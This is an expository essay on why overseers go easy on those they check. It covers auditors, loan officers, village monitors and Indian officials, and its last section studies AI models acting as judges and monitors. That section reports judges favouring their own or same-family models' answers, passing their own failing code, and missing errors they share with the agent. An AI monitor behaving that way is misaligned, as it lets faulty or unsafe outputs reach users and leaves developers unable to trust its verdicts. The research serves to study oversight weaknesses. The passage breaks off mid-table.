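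The favourable opinions were probably too lenient, although auditors may get better information from old classmates they trust. Companies with connected auditors used more accruals that their circumstances didn't explain, and they were more likely to have to lower their reported profits later. Their share prices also responded less to a given surprise in profits, so investors seem to have trusted their accounts less.

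The connected auditors also earned higher fees. Guan and colleagues interpret this as reciprocity, with the auditor and the executive doing each other favours. If they are right, the executive could reward the auditor with higher fees, and having been classmates gave the auditor reason to trust that he would.

The study doesn't fully separate knowing a client from depending on one. Auditors weren't assigned to companies at random, and an executive who wanted a lenient audit may have looked for someone he knew. That auditor might have been just as lenient towards a stranger who paid the same fee. A shared university is also a crude measure of friendship, since many of these pairs probably never met as students. That should make any real effect of friendship harder to detect.

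The result may also depend on the setting. In CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*, Wu Donghui, who co-wrote the study, says law enforcement in China is weak and *guanxi*, or personal connections, matter a great deal in business. He thinks trust between the two sides made collusion easier. The same trust might do less harm where a lenient auditor is more likely to end up in court.

Wu also worked on a study of auditors' social ties to members of the client's audit committee, for example when a member was a professor or dean at the auditor's old university. According to CUHK, auditors with such ties were less likely to attach reservations to their opinions. Here the auditor shares context with another overseer, so shareholders may lose both checks.

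### What rotation can gain and lose

A principal that rotates overseers among clients every few years, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors, loses some of their knowledge of the client but gets more candid reports. An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose an overseer detects more wrongdoing each year but reports a smaller share of it, except that she reports 90% of what she detects when a successor is about to take over, because the successor might find whatever she has hidden.

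| Year of the relationship | Detected | Share of that reported | What the principal learns | What it learns if a successor is due next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 48% | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 49% | 63% |
| 4 | 75% | 60% | 45% | 68% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 72% |

In this example, the principal learns of 49% of wrongdoing on average over a three-year term and 50% over a five-year term, so the exact length of the term hardly matters. Both averages would be about 44% if overseers ignored the coming successor, so much of the benefit of rotation comes before anyone has left. The last year is the best because the overseer knows the client well and also has a reason to be honest.

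### Loan officers who expect a successor

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found a last-year effect of this kind among loan officers at a large bank in Argentina. An officer recommended how much to lend to each of her firms, then rated the firm's risk each month from 1 (safest) to 5. A poor rating could therefore reflect badly on her earlier recommendation, which accountants would call a self-review threat. Bank policy recommended that officers stay with a firm for no more than three years.

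The researchers compared her ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms. The following details come from their 2008 draft. During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic than the other banks' and worse at predicting which firms would default. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, once the researchers allowed for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, the difference was 28 percentage points.

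Officers presumably knew more about a firm after two years than after two months, so a loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain the decline. They seem to have known about the bad risks and kept quiet until a successor was likely to arrive.

The improvement also occurred in relationships that weren't handed to someone new in the third year, so the prospect of a successor was enough. A second set of ratings, which a computer calculated from each firm's accounts and repayment record, showed no such pattern, so the firms themselves probably hadn't changed.

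Officers' careers gave them good reason to behave this way. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If her successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. A new officer could downgrade a firm in her first six months without harming her own career, so she had no reason to protect her predecessor. The threat of rotation made no difference to the oldest quarter of officers, who probably had less need to prove themselves.

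An officer could behave like this without being fond of a borrower or depending on its money. Rotation worked because someone with no stake in the officer's earlier decisions would soon read the same file. The bank also used officers' extra candour. Its lending responded more to their ratings near the end of the third year.

Rotation depends on the bank being able to tell who is at fault for a bad loan. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, also studied loan officers and found that rotation can make performance worse when the relevant information is soft. Suppose an officer lends to a shop because the owner seems reliable, then moves on, and the shop stops paying a year later. The first officer can blame the second for collecting poorly, and the second can blame the first for making a poor loan. If the bank can't tell who is right, both have less reason to work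 hard.

If the first officer ignored hard information, such as a record of late payments, the bank can tell who was at fault. Rotation should therefore help most when a newcomer can find the evidence in a file. It helps less when the overseer mainly contributes her impressions of people, which also take longest to replace.

### When an audit partner moves on

Audit firms often keep a client but change the partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied compulsory partner changes in China using data on audit adjustments, the corrections that an auditor gets a company to make before it publishes its accounts. Unlike published accounts, these corrections show the auditor's own work.

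Adjustments were more frequent in the outgoing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase before the change resembles the loan officers' behaviour. The increase after it suggests that a new partner sees things her predecessor missed or excused, even though she knows less about the client. Companies might also have made more mistakes in those years, but there is no obvious reason they would do so just before a partner left.

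American evidence suggests the opposite. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that companies' accounts were worse in a new partner's first two years than in the previous partner's last two. The problem was mainly limited to the first year at the four largest audit firms but lasted at least three years at other firms. The change also seemed harder for smaller offices and for partners without a local specialism in the client's industry, as one would expect if the cause is lost knowledge.

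However, the comparison may be unfair to new partners. If outgoing partners become more careful because a successor is coming, their work in their last two years is unusually good. A new partner could do worse than that and still do better than her predecessor did halfway through the relationship.

In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2020) used data from the American audit regulator for 2008 to 2014. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reports that they focused on six large audit firms' clients, which made up about 85% of the value of the American stock market. On average, they found no decline in audit quality as a partner stayed longer with a client, and little sign that a new partner brought a useful fresh look.

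Companies did, however, announce more corrections to previously published accounts in the first two years after a rotation. Because these corrections concern past accounts, some probably came from new partners finding their predecessors' mistakes, though the increase could also reflect badly on the new partners.

Partners also spent more hours on the audit after a rotation, while fees fell, and both changes reversed over time. The audit firms seem to have paid for much of the new partner's learning themselves. They had incoming partners shadow the outgoing ones before taking over, which preserves knowledge but may also pass on the old partner's excuses for the client.

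The Chinese and American results may differ because American partners already have to worry about inspections and lawsuits, so the arrival of a successor may do little more to keep them honest. The studies also use different measures, and an auditor can get a company to correct many small errors without changing how often it later has to reissue its accounts.

### The American and European rules

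Under rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the lead partner on the audit of an American listed company and the partner who reviews the audit must both leave after five years and stay away for another five. The company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory auditor rotation when Congress was considering the act, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

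The European Union goes further, with a 2014 regulation that requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Leading partners have to rotate after seven years, or sooner if a member state sets a shorter limit.

Rotating the partner breaks up a friendship, but the same firm still earns the fee and can press the new partner to keep the client happy. Rotating the firm also limits how much future income a firm can protect by being lenient. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 20,000 a year from a client. If it expects to stay for another 20 years, it could lose 400,000 by annoying the client. With two years left before compulsory rotation, it could lose only 40,000, and in the last year it has no future audit fees to protect, though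 it may still hope to sell the company other services afterwards.

The American finding that a new partner brings little benefit therefore doesn't show whether the European rule of changing firms works. Changing the firm could improve candour more than changing the partner, but it also loses more knowledge, because the old firm's junior staff and working papers go too. A new partner at the same firm can still ask the colleague who counted the stock last year.

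A fixed period away doesn't always end an audit partner's relationship with a client. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* examined partners who returned to a former client once they were allowed to. Partners were more likely to return to companies whose auditors had demanded larger corrections just before the old partner became available again. The returning partners then attached reservations to their opinions on these clients less often, which suggests they treated them more favourably. Companies may have asked for a partner they remembered as easy-going, which they could do because they were still paying the firm.

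A principal could instead leave an auditor in place long enough to learn the client's business, but remove the need to please the client to keep the job. Duflo and colleagues suggest that if a reform like Gujarat's were applied to financial audits, where learning a client's books is expensive, an authority might assign each auditor for longer than a year. They knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly, so they had no example to show whether auditors would stay candid under such an arrangement.

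## Do neighbours and local officials oversee better than outsiders?

A farmer's neighbour walks past his field every day, so she already knows whether he has planted it or sold the seed. An auditor may need a year or more to learn a client's business, and she takes much of what she learns with her when she leaves. A principal who could use the neighbour's knowledge would get it at almost no cost, provided that the neighbour acts on what she knows.

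### Borrowers who watch each other

Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, credited this kind of knowledge with much of the success of the Grameen Bank, which makes small loans in Bangladesh. At the time, the bank made about 475,000 loans a month, averaging $70, to groups of about five farmers who had chosen one another. All members were responsible for repaying the group's loans, and none could borrow again until the group had paid what it owed. About 2% of the loans defaulted, compared with 60% to 70% at some other lenders.

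Borrowers can take risks at the bank's expense. Suppose a farmer borrows 100 and owes 120. A safe crop brings in 200 with a probability of 90%, and a risky one brings in 270 with a probability of 50%. If his crop fails, he earns nothing and cannot repay. The safe crop is worth more on average, 180 against 135. But because the bank bears the loss when he fails, the farmer expects to keep 75 from the risky crop and only 72 from the safe one, so he plants the risky one.

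Now suppose two neighbours cosign each other's loans, and a farmer whose crop succeeds must pay an extra 30 if his neighbour's fails. This extra payment costs each farmer 7.50 on average if both plant the risky crop, but 2.70 if both plant the safe one. Each expects to keep 67.50 from the risky crop and 69.30 from the safe one, so they agree to plant the safe crop.

The farmers still have to be able to see each other's fields. If one farmer could secretly switch to the risky crop, he would expect to keep 73.50, and his neighbour would lose 10.80. The bank can't tell who has switched, but the neighbour can, and the possible loss gives him good reason to look.

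Neighbours might conspire against the bank, and Stiglitz assumes that they do cooperate, to the point of agreeing never to report each other. Cosigning still works because it changes what the two of them want to do. The bank doesn't need a report, as Tirole's factory owner does, because it can see for itself whether it has been repaid. The model doesn't cover farmers who hide a good harvest and refuse to pay, and Stiglitz thinks weak courts are one reason private lenders in poor countries make little use of the idea.

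Cosigning also moves risk from a bank to farmers who are less able to bear it. Stiglitz shows that borrowers still gain when the cosigner's payment is small, since they can borrow more, but he doesn't show this for large payments. He expects the arrangement to fail in large groups, where each member would rather leave the monitoring to others than do it and make enemies.

Grameen's low default rate could have causes other than neighbours' oversight. Reliable farmers will tend to choose one another as partners, and the threat of losing future loans may get people to repay even if nobody is watching them.

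### Chiefs who know who can pay

*Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2022) provides randomised evidence on local knowledge from a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The experiment randomly assigned property tax collection to local chiefs in some neighbourhoods and to state agents in others, covering 45,162 properties. Here the households are the agents, the collector is the overseer and the government is the principal.

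The share of households that paid was 3.2 percentage points higher under the chiefs than under the state agents, and revenue was 44% higher. If the average payment was similar under both, only about 7% of households paid the state agents, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The chiefs also took more bribes. Balán and colleagues found no damage to trust in government or to people's willingness to pay tax, and the government still gained substantial revenue. But the revenue figures exclude the bribes households paid, which should matter to a principal who cares about citizens as well as revenue.

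In a third set of neighbourhoods, state agents consulted the chief before going out to collect. The results suggest that chiefs did better mainly because they knew which households were likely to pay. They don't seem to have been more persuasive at the door. Suppose 10 households in 100 would pay if asked, and a collector has time to visit 50. A stranger who picks houses at random will find about five of the ten, while a chief who knows the street might find eight.

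This is a narrower skill than catching people who cheat. A chief who wants to use his time well may leave alone a household that could pay but would make trouble. The experiment is good evidence that local overseers know useful things, but weaker evidence that they will confront their neighbours.

### Loan officers from the same community

Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2017), in *Cultural proximity and loan outcomes*, tested whether loan officers favour borrowers of their own religion or caste. They studied an Indian bank that rotated its officers, so a borrower could get an officer from his own group without either of them arranging it.

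Borrowers whose loan officer came from their own group got more credit, had to put up less collateral, and repaid better. The better repayment suggests that officers weren't favouring their own people out of sympathy, since such loans should have gone bad more often.

Two other results suggest that officers knew more about borrowers from their own group. Loan sizes varied more when officer and borrower came from the same group, as one would expect if the officer could tell good borrowers from bad ones. An officer who just liked her own group would probably lend more to everyone in it. Repayment also stayed better after the officer had left. The Argentine loan officers in the previous section hid bad news until a successor was due, but here the successor's arrival didn't reveal many bad loans. Fisman and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation is that shared culture helps lenders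 and borrowers communicate information.

Only borrowers whose loan officer comes from their own group get the benefit of a shared background. Fisman told the American Economic Association (2017) that minority borrowers are less likely to meet such an officer when banks employ few minority officers. A bank can therefore judge some borrowers well and others badly even if none of its officers is prejudiced.

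### Auditors and villagers on the same road

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared outsiders and neighbours as overseers in an experiment across 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road. The projects cost about $8,900 on average. In each village, an elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and explained its spending at three public meetings.

The meetings were a weak check. They usually drew 30 to 50 people, mostly from the village elite, although the average village had about 2,500 adults. Javanese villagers consider it rude to turn up without an invitation, and the village head sent the invitations. A head who was taking a share of the money could therefore choose his own overseers.

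In 283 of the villages, people learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely check the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Separately, Olken arranged for 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting to go out in about two-thirds of the villages. In half of those villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form.

To find out how much money was missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the likely cost with what the village claimed to have spent. His team had also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

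The audits reduced the share of spending that went missing from 27.7% to 19.2%. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, because villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit.

The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural faults such as missing receipts, and there was almost never enough evidence to prosecute anyone. This may be why so much money still disappeared. The auditors also didn't check who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to be working on the road, perhaps because hiring relatives had become a safer way to benefit than stealing gravel. Unlike the villagers, an auditor from the capital wouldn't know who was related to the project's head.

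The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, but total missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, but missing materials didn't fall, and materials made up most of the cost.

A common way to steal wages was to persuade villagers to work for free and then bill the project for their labour. A worker who discovered this could demand the money for himself. Stolen gravel makes the road wear out sooner, which harms each villager only a little, so each can hope that somebody else will complain, as Stiglitz worried would happen in large groups. In support of this explanation, Olken found that the invitations did less to protect wages where more workers came from outside the village and so couldn't attend.

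Olken doubts that villagers simply knew more about wages than about materials, because they were more likely to suspect corruption where materials were overpriced and not where wages were missing. But they were also no more likely to suspect it where materials were missing, and missing materials accounted for nearly all the missing money. Villagers may not have known how much gravel was missing, since Olken needed engineers to find out. Ignorance and a lack of personal incentive could both have kept them quiet.

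The comment forms reduced missing spending only when children took them home from school. The reduction was roughly five to nine percentage points, though it was not statistically significant in every version of the estimate. When neighbourhood heads handed out the forms, missing spending did not fall, but the comments were more favourable, apparently because the heads had given the forms to people who would say nice things.

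### When villagers expect an auditor

Because Olken assigned audits and invitations independently, some villages had both. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed his data to see whether the two worked together. They combined the villages that received only invitations with those that also received comment forms. The table gives missing spending for the villages where schools distributed the invitations.

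| | No special audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| No extra participation | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools, with or without comment forms | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Villagers alone did nearly as well as auditors alone. Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that villagers' participation reduced missing spending by 8 to 10 points when there was no audit and by almost nothing when there was one. They calculate that participation was nearly three times as cost-effective as auditing. But missing spending hardly changed where neighbourhood heads handed out the invitations.

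If an audit was coming, villagers were less likely to attend meetings or raise problems, especially problems involving corruption. They may have thought the auditors would deal with such problems. If so, Olken's averages understate how well neighbours would oversee on their own, since almost half of his villages were certain to be audited.

This result is promising but less secure than Olken's main one. Gonzalez and colleagues looked for the pattern after the experiment, in groups much smaller than the whole sample, and the table shows the distribution method that had worked better. A new experiment would have to confirm the result before a government cancelled its audits.

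### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Much of the optimism about community monitoring goes back to a trial in Ugandan clinics by Björkman and Svensson (2009). According to Gonzalez and colleagues, public services in that trial improved when local people helped hold them to account. A later, larger Ugandan trial by Raffler, Posner and Parkerson provided only limited evidence that more community monitoring makes officials behave better.

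The larger trial should count for more, because chance affects it less. As an invented example, suppose one trial covers four times as many clinics as another. Its random error will be about half as large, so a statistician combining the two would normally give it four times the weight. If the small early trial found a 20% improvement and the large one found none, the combined estimate would be 4%, so an impressive early result can shrink a lot when a larger trial is added.

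The first result could still be correct for the clinics where it was found. Those clinics may have been worse to begin with, or the people who ran the programme there may have run it better. But the later trial undermines the general claim that a government can improve its clinics by getting patients to monitor them.

It also complicates Olken's explanation. He suggested that community monitoring might suit services such as medical care, where each person has a stake in being treated properly. If monitoring does little in clinics, something other than a personal stake must be missing. Patients may lack knowledge, since they can see that a nurse is absent but can't easily tell whether a diagnosis is wrong. They may also lack the power to make the clinic respond.

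### Officials who go home

The Indian Administrative Service, which had about 3,600 officers in 2014, runs India's main government departments. Each officer is assigned to one state for life, sometimes their home state. Their work goes well beyond oversight, but like honest overseers, they have to refuse improper requests from local politicians.

Officers posted to their home states look no worse than others in a simple comparison. However, candidates with better entrance exam results had first claim on home postings, so their ability could hide some harm from serving close to home. *Organization of the State* (Xu, Bertrand and Burgess, 2021) avoids this problem by using chance variation in who competed for home postings. Officers competed with people from the same state and caste category who joined in the same year, so an officer who happened to have no such competitors was much more likely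 to be posted home, whatever her exam result.

The researchers asked 831 senior people in government, politics, business, the media and charities to rate officers from 1 to 5. Officers posted home because of this accident scored 0.28 points lower for effectiveness, about half the gap between officers who had been suspended and those who hadn't. They scored 0.48 points lower for resisting improper political pressure. They were also more likely to be suspended, usually over corruption, though suspensions are rare and sometimes political.

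Ratings are opinions, so they could reflect an assumption that officials with local relatives are corrupt. Xu and colleagues found little sign that raters held home-state officers to a different standard, and the gap in ratings remained when they compared only officers rated by the same person.

Home-state officers did worse than outsiders mainly in the more corrupt states. In the less corrupt states, they did about as well or slightly better. Local ties seem to help officers do whatever is rewarded where they work. Corrupt states may differ in other ways, but the pattern held when the researchers controlled for differences in human development.

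An earlier version of the study, *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance*, found that home-state officers were nevertheless more likely to be promoted late in their careers. New chief ministers, who lead state governments, favoured officers from their own home districts. Such an officer has little reason to disappoint local politicians, because one of them may decide her next job.

Other Indian evidence is more favourable to local officers. Vaishnav and Khosla, in *The Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data*, report that officers with strong local ties are often associated with better public services. The two findings concern different outcomes, and an officer could get schools built while giving the contracts to friends. The link with better services may also partly reflect who got posted home, because good exam results helped candidates who wanted a home posting to get one.

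### When local knowledge pays off

Local overseers did best where they knew something that an outsider couldn't easily find out. A Congolese state agent has no record of which households will pay, and an Indian bank can't judge a borrower's reliability from a form. But an engineer from anywhere can dig a hole in a road and measure the gravel, and may then know more about it than the villagers who live beside it.

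Knowledge was not enough when the overseer had nothing to gain from using it. In Olken's comparison of wages and materials, the villagers, the officials and the road were the same. The main difference was whether a villager who complained might get money back, although he may also have known more about his own wages. In India's more corrupt states, an officer may gain more by going along with her friends than by doing her job. State bank examiners raised the same concern, because they had reasons to protect the local economy.

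It also helps if the principal can check the result without trusting the overseer. A government can count the tax a chief collects, and a bank can see which loans its customers repay. Both can tolerate a lot of favouritism as long as the total is better than an outsider would achieve. An Indian official's work is harder to add up, because the median officer passes through 13 departments and stays in a post for 14 months. Xu and colleagues therefore had to rely on ratings, and the government has much the same difficulty in judging its officials.

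These conditions tend to occur together, so a few studies can't establish which matters most. But the Congolese experiment suggests that a principal can sometimes separate them. If a chief's advantage is that he knows whom to visit, he can tell a state agent this and let the agent collect the money. The chief might then protect his friends by describing them as poor, but the government could discourage this by sending agents to a few of the houses he told them to skip.

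## Do AI models go easy on their own work and on that of similar models?

A language model that checks another copy of itself doesn't learn more by being close, as a neighbour or a resident examiner can. Both copies had the same training, so the overseer knows hardly anything that the agent didn't know when it made its mistake. It can still catch some errors, as a writer does when she rereads her own letter the next morning. But it may score text that resembles its own too generously, or accept a mistake because it would have made the same one.

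### How one model grades another

A developer that wants to compare two chatbots on thousands of questions can't afford to have people read every answer, so it often has another model, the judge, evaluate them. The judge may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or mark each item on a checklist as met or not. The developer usually hides which model wrote each answer. It also asks for each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, because the order affects the verdict. In Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 changed its verdict 25% of the time when the order changed, and the much weaker Llama 2 changed its verdict 89% of the time.

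Developers also use judges in training, where a model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge favours its own style, its scoring errors can build up. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that a model trained on its own verdicts may learn to satisfy its own preferences without improving at the task.

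The judge is often the same model as the agent, or a closely related one. This is partly because a developer always has its own models available, and partly because a model that is good at a task is often good at judging it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that models that solve more problems also tend to be better at judging other models' solutions, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A developer looking for the most capable judge may therefore choose the model it wants to test.

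### Recognising its own text, or just liking the style

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by people and by the other models. All three tended to rate their own summaries above the others, a bias known as self-preference. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when asked which summary it had written.

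To see whether recognition was behind the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. In another test, the researchers put the wrong author's name on each summary. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary with their own name on it, but on the other set the labels made no clear difference. (Self-attribution bias is a separate effect, which depends on whether the conversation presents an action as the judge's own.)

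A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, if it writes in a style it prefers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and a text has low perplexity if the model gave most of the text's words a high probability. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model.

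Wataoka and colleagues used a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Most of the open models they examined rated low-perplexity text (text that is more predictable to the model) more highly than people did, and for most judges it made little difference whether the text was their own. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexity figures for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, so they couldn't test whether low perplexity explains its preference for its own answers.

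If a model judges its own work leniently mainly because the writing is familiar, hiding the author's name won't help much. The model will also tend to be lenient towards any other model that writes like it.

### Is its own answer simply better?

A model that ranks its own answers first may be right to do so. In the comparisons that Wataoka and colleagues used to measure GPT-4's bias, people preferred GPT-4's answer about 88% of the time, so a judge that always chose GPT-4's answer would usually have agreed with them.

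Chen and colleagues separated merit from favouritism by using questions with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The researchers measured favouritism in cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. A judge that chose its own answer showed legitimate self-preference if that answer was correct and harmful self-preference if it was incorrect.

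Strong models were usually right when they preferred their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer to a mathematics problem. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge and another model disagree on 100 problems, and the judge has the right answer to 96 of them. If the judge chooses its own answer in all 96 cases and in three of the other four, about 97% of its self-preference is legitimate, but as an overseer it has missed three of its four mistakes.

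This may also explain why two findings about model size seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models favoured their own wrong answers more often, whereas *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models. *Beyond the Surface* compared the scores each judge gave its own answers with more neutral scores for the same answers, and it pooled good and bad answers. A large model has fewer bad answers to overrate, so its average self-preference can be lower even if it overrates each bad answer more.

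A model that chooses its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favouring itself either. A problem that was too hard for it to solve is probably also hard for it to judge, so it might choose a wrong answer from any source. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

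On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being the better of two answers. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only 19 points depended on who had written the answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, accounting for the ratings of other models' wrong answers removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and in about half of the experiments the remainder was too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models still tended to show more self-preference, but they made so few mistakes that some of those estimates are based on only a few dozen wrong answers.

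This is only partly good news for a principal, because the judge is less biased than it seemed but still approves wrong answers. Most of the problem is then that the judge fails to detect errors, so a developer would gain more from a judge that can solve the task than from one that is strictly neutral.

### Favouring the whole family

Even when a model doesn't grade its own work, the grades can be biased if the grader favours work by models in its own family. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and much of their training, such as the large and small versions of Qwen.

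*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing how a judge treats its own model family with how it treats others is a poor test of family preference, because it mostly measures which family is better. The study used four open model families, and no judge graded its own output. Qwen looked heavily biased on this test and Yi looked almost perfectly fair, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

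Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Yi's answers won 49.7% of comparisons when a Yi model judged them and 42.1% when models from the other families did. Qwen's answers won 62.0% with a Qwen judge and 54.4% with the others. Both families were biased toward their own answers by 7.6 percentage points. Yi's bias had been hidden because its answers were weak, so the bias raised their win rate only to about average.

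Judges from all four model families favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the estimated effect fell by 61%. This fits Wataoka's explanation, but some family preference remained, and the analysis can't show that predictability causes the part that disappeared.

Not every study finds the effect in every model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favored models from their own families, but it found no such preference in Llama or Mistral judges. In Awuni's data, the effect was smallest for Llama.

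Pombal and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on checklists whose items a computer could verify, such as whether a text avoids commas or a program passes a test. Clear criteria didn't remove the bias. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as to pass failing code from unrelated models. That ratio makes the bias look worse than it is because it compares small numbers; GPT-5 judged 97% of all the items correctly. On the simpler instructions, only two of the twelve judge models favoured themselves clearly more than chance would explain.

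AI judges can also favor models from their own family when assessing safety. *CAREBench* (2026) tested whether models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, answer children safely, and used several models as judges. The judges were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. This hardly changed the ranking of the models, but the same leniency in a monitor could let more unsafe answers reach children.

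In a medical test with eight judges, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Those two answers included the judge's own, so part of the gap could be self-preference.

### Mistakes that models share

A judge that doesn't favour any model can still make the same mistakes as the agent it monitors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On a second, larger set of models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second, after allowing for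 other features of the models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes a more refined measure, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA. It asks how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For questions with k options, chance agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

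where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, which are roughly their accuracies. The first term is the chance that two unrelated models are both right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. Observed agreement is also based on probabilities. If one model gives two options 70% and 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the chance that they pick the same one is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%.

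A similarity score of 0 means that two models agree no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means that they always agree. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance, so if they agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42. Two models that are each right on half the questions would agree on about 33% by chance, so if they agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.40. The first pair agrees much more often, but nearly all of the difference comes from being right more often.

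Goel and colleagues used this measure to study nine judges grading 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this is deserved, since accurate models also resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges.

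In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the large Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues call judges' higher scores for similar models "affinity bias", after recruiters' preference for candidates who resemble them. But the scores may not reflect a preference, because a judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right whenever it would make the same mistake. The result is also only a correlation. To show that similarity causes the higher scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that cleanly.

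To see how similarity changes with capability, the researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then measured how similar each model was to those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Question difficulty explained little of the increase, and the trend was stronger in models that had been trained further to follow instructions.

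The comparison is between weaker and stronger models available by early 2025, so it does not show whether models became more alike over time. Today's models are far more capable, and developers now put much more effort into training them to reason, so the trend may have continued or changed. If it has continued, developers will find it hardest to get an independent check on their best models, whose mistakes people are also least able to spot.

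Even a less capable overseer can add information if it has learned different things from the model it oversees. Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes, partly because the weaker model knew some things the stronger one didn't.

### How many errors get past the monitor

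When a monitor shares an AI agent's blind spots, more of the agent's errors can go undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes an error on 10% of its tasks and its monitor misses 20% of errors on average across agents. If the monitor misses this agent's errors at the same rate, 2% of tasks end in an undetected error. If shared blind spots raise that rate to 60%, 6% of tasks do.

The developer might not notice, because the monitor's average miss rate could still be 20%, for example if it missed 10% of the errors of four unrelated agents and 60% of this one's. The table shows the results over 1,000 tasks, in which the agent makes 100 errors.

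| Monitoring | Share of this agent's errors missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with no special blind spots for this agent | 20% | 20 |
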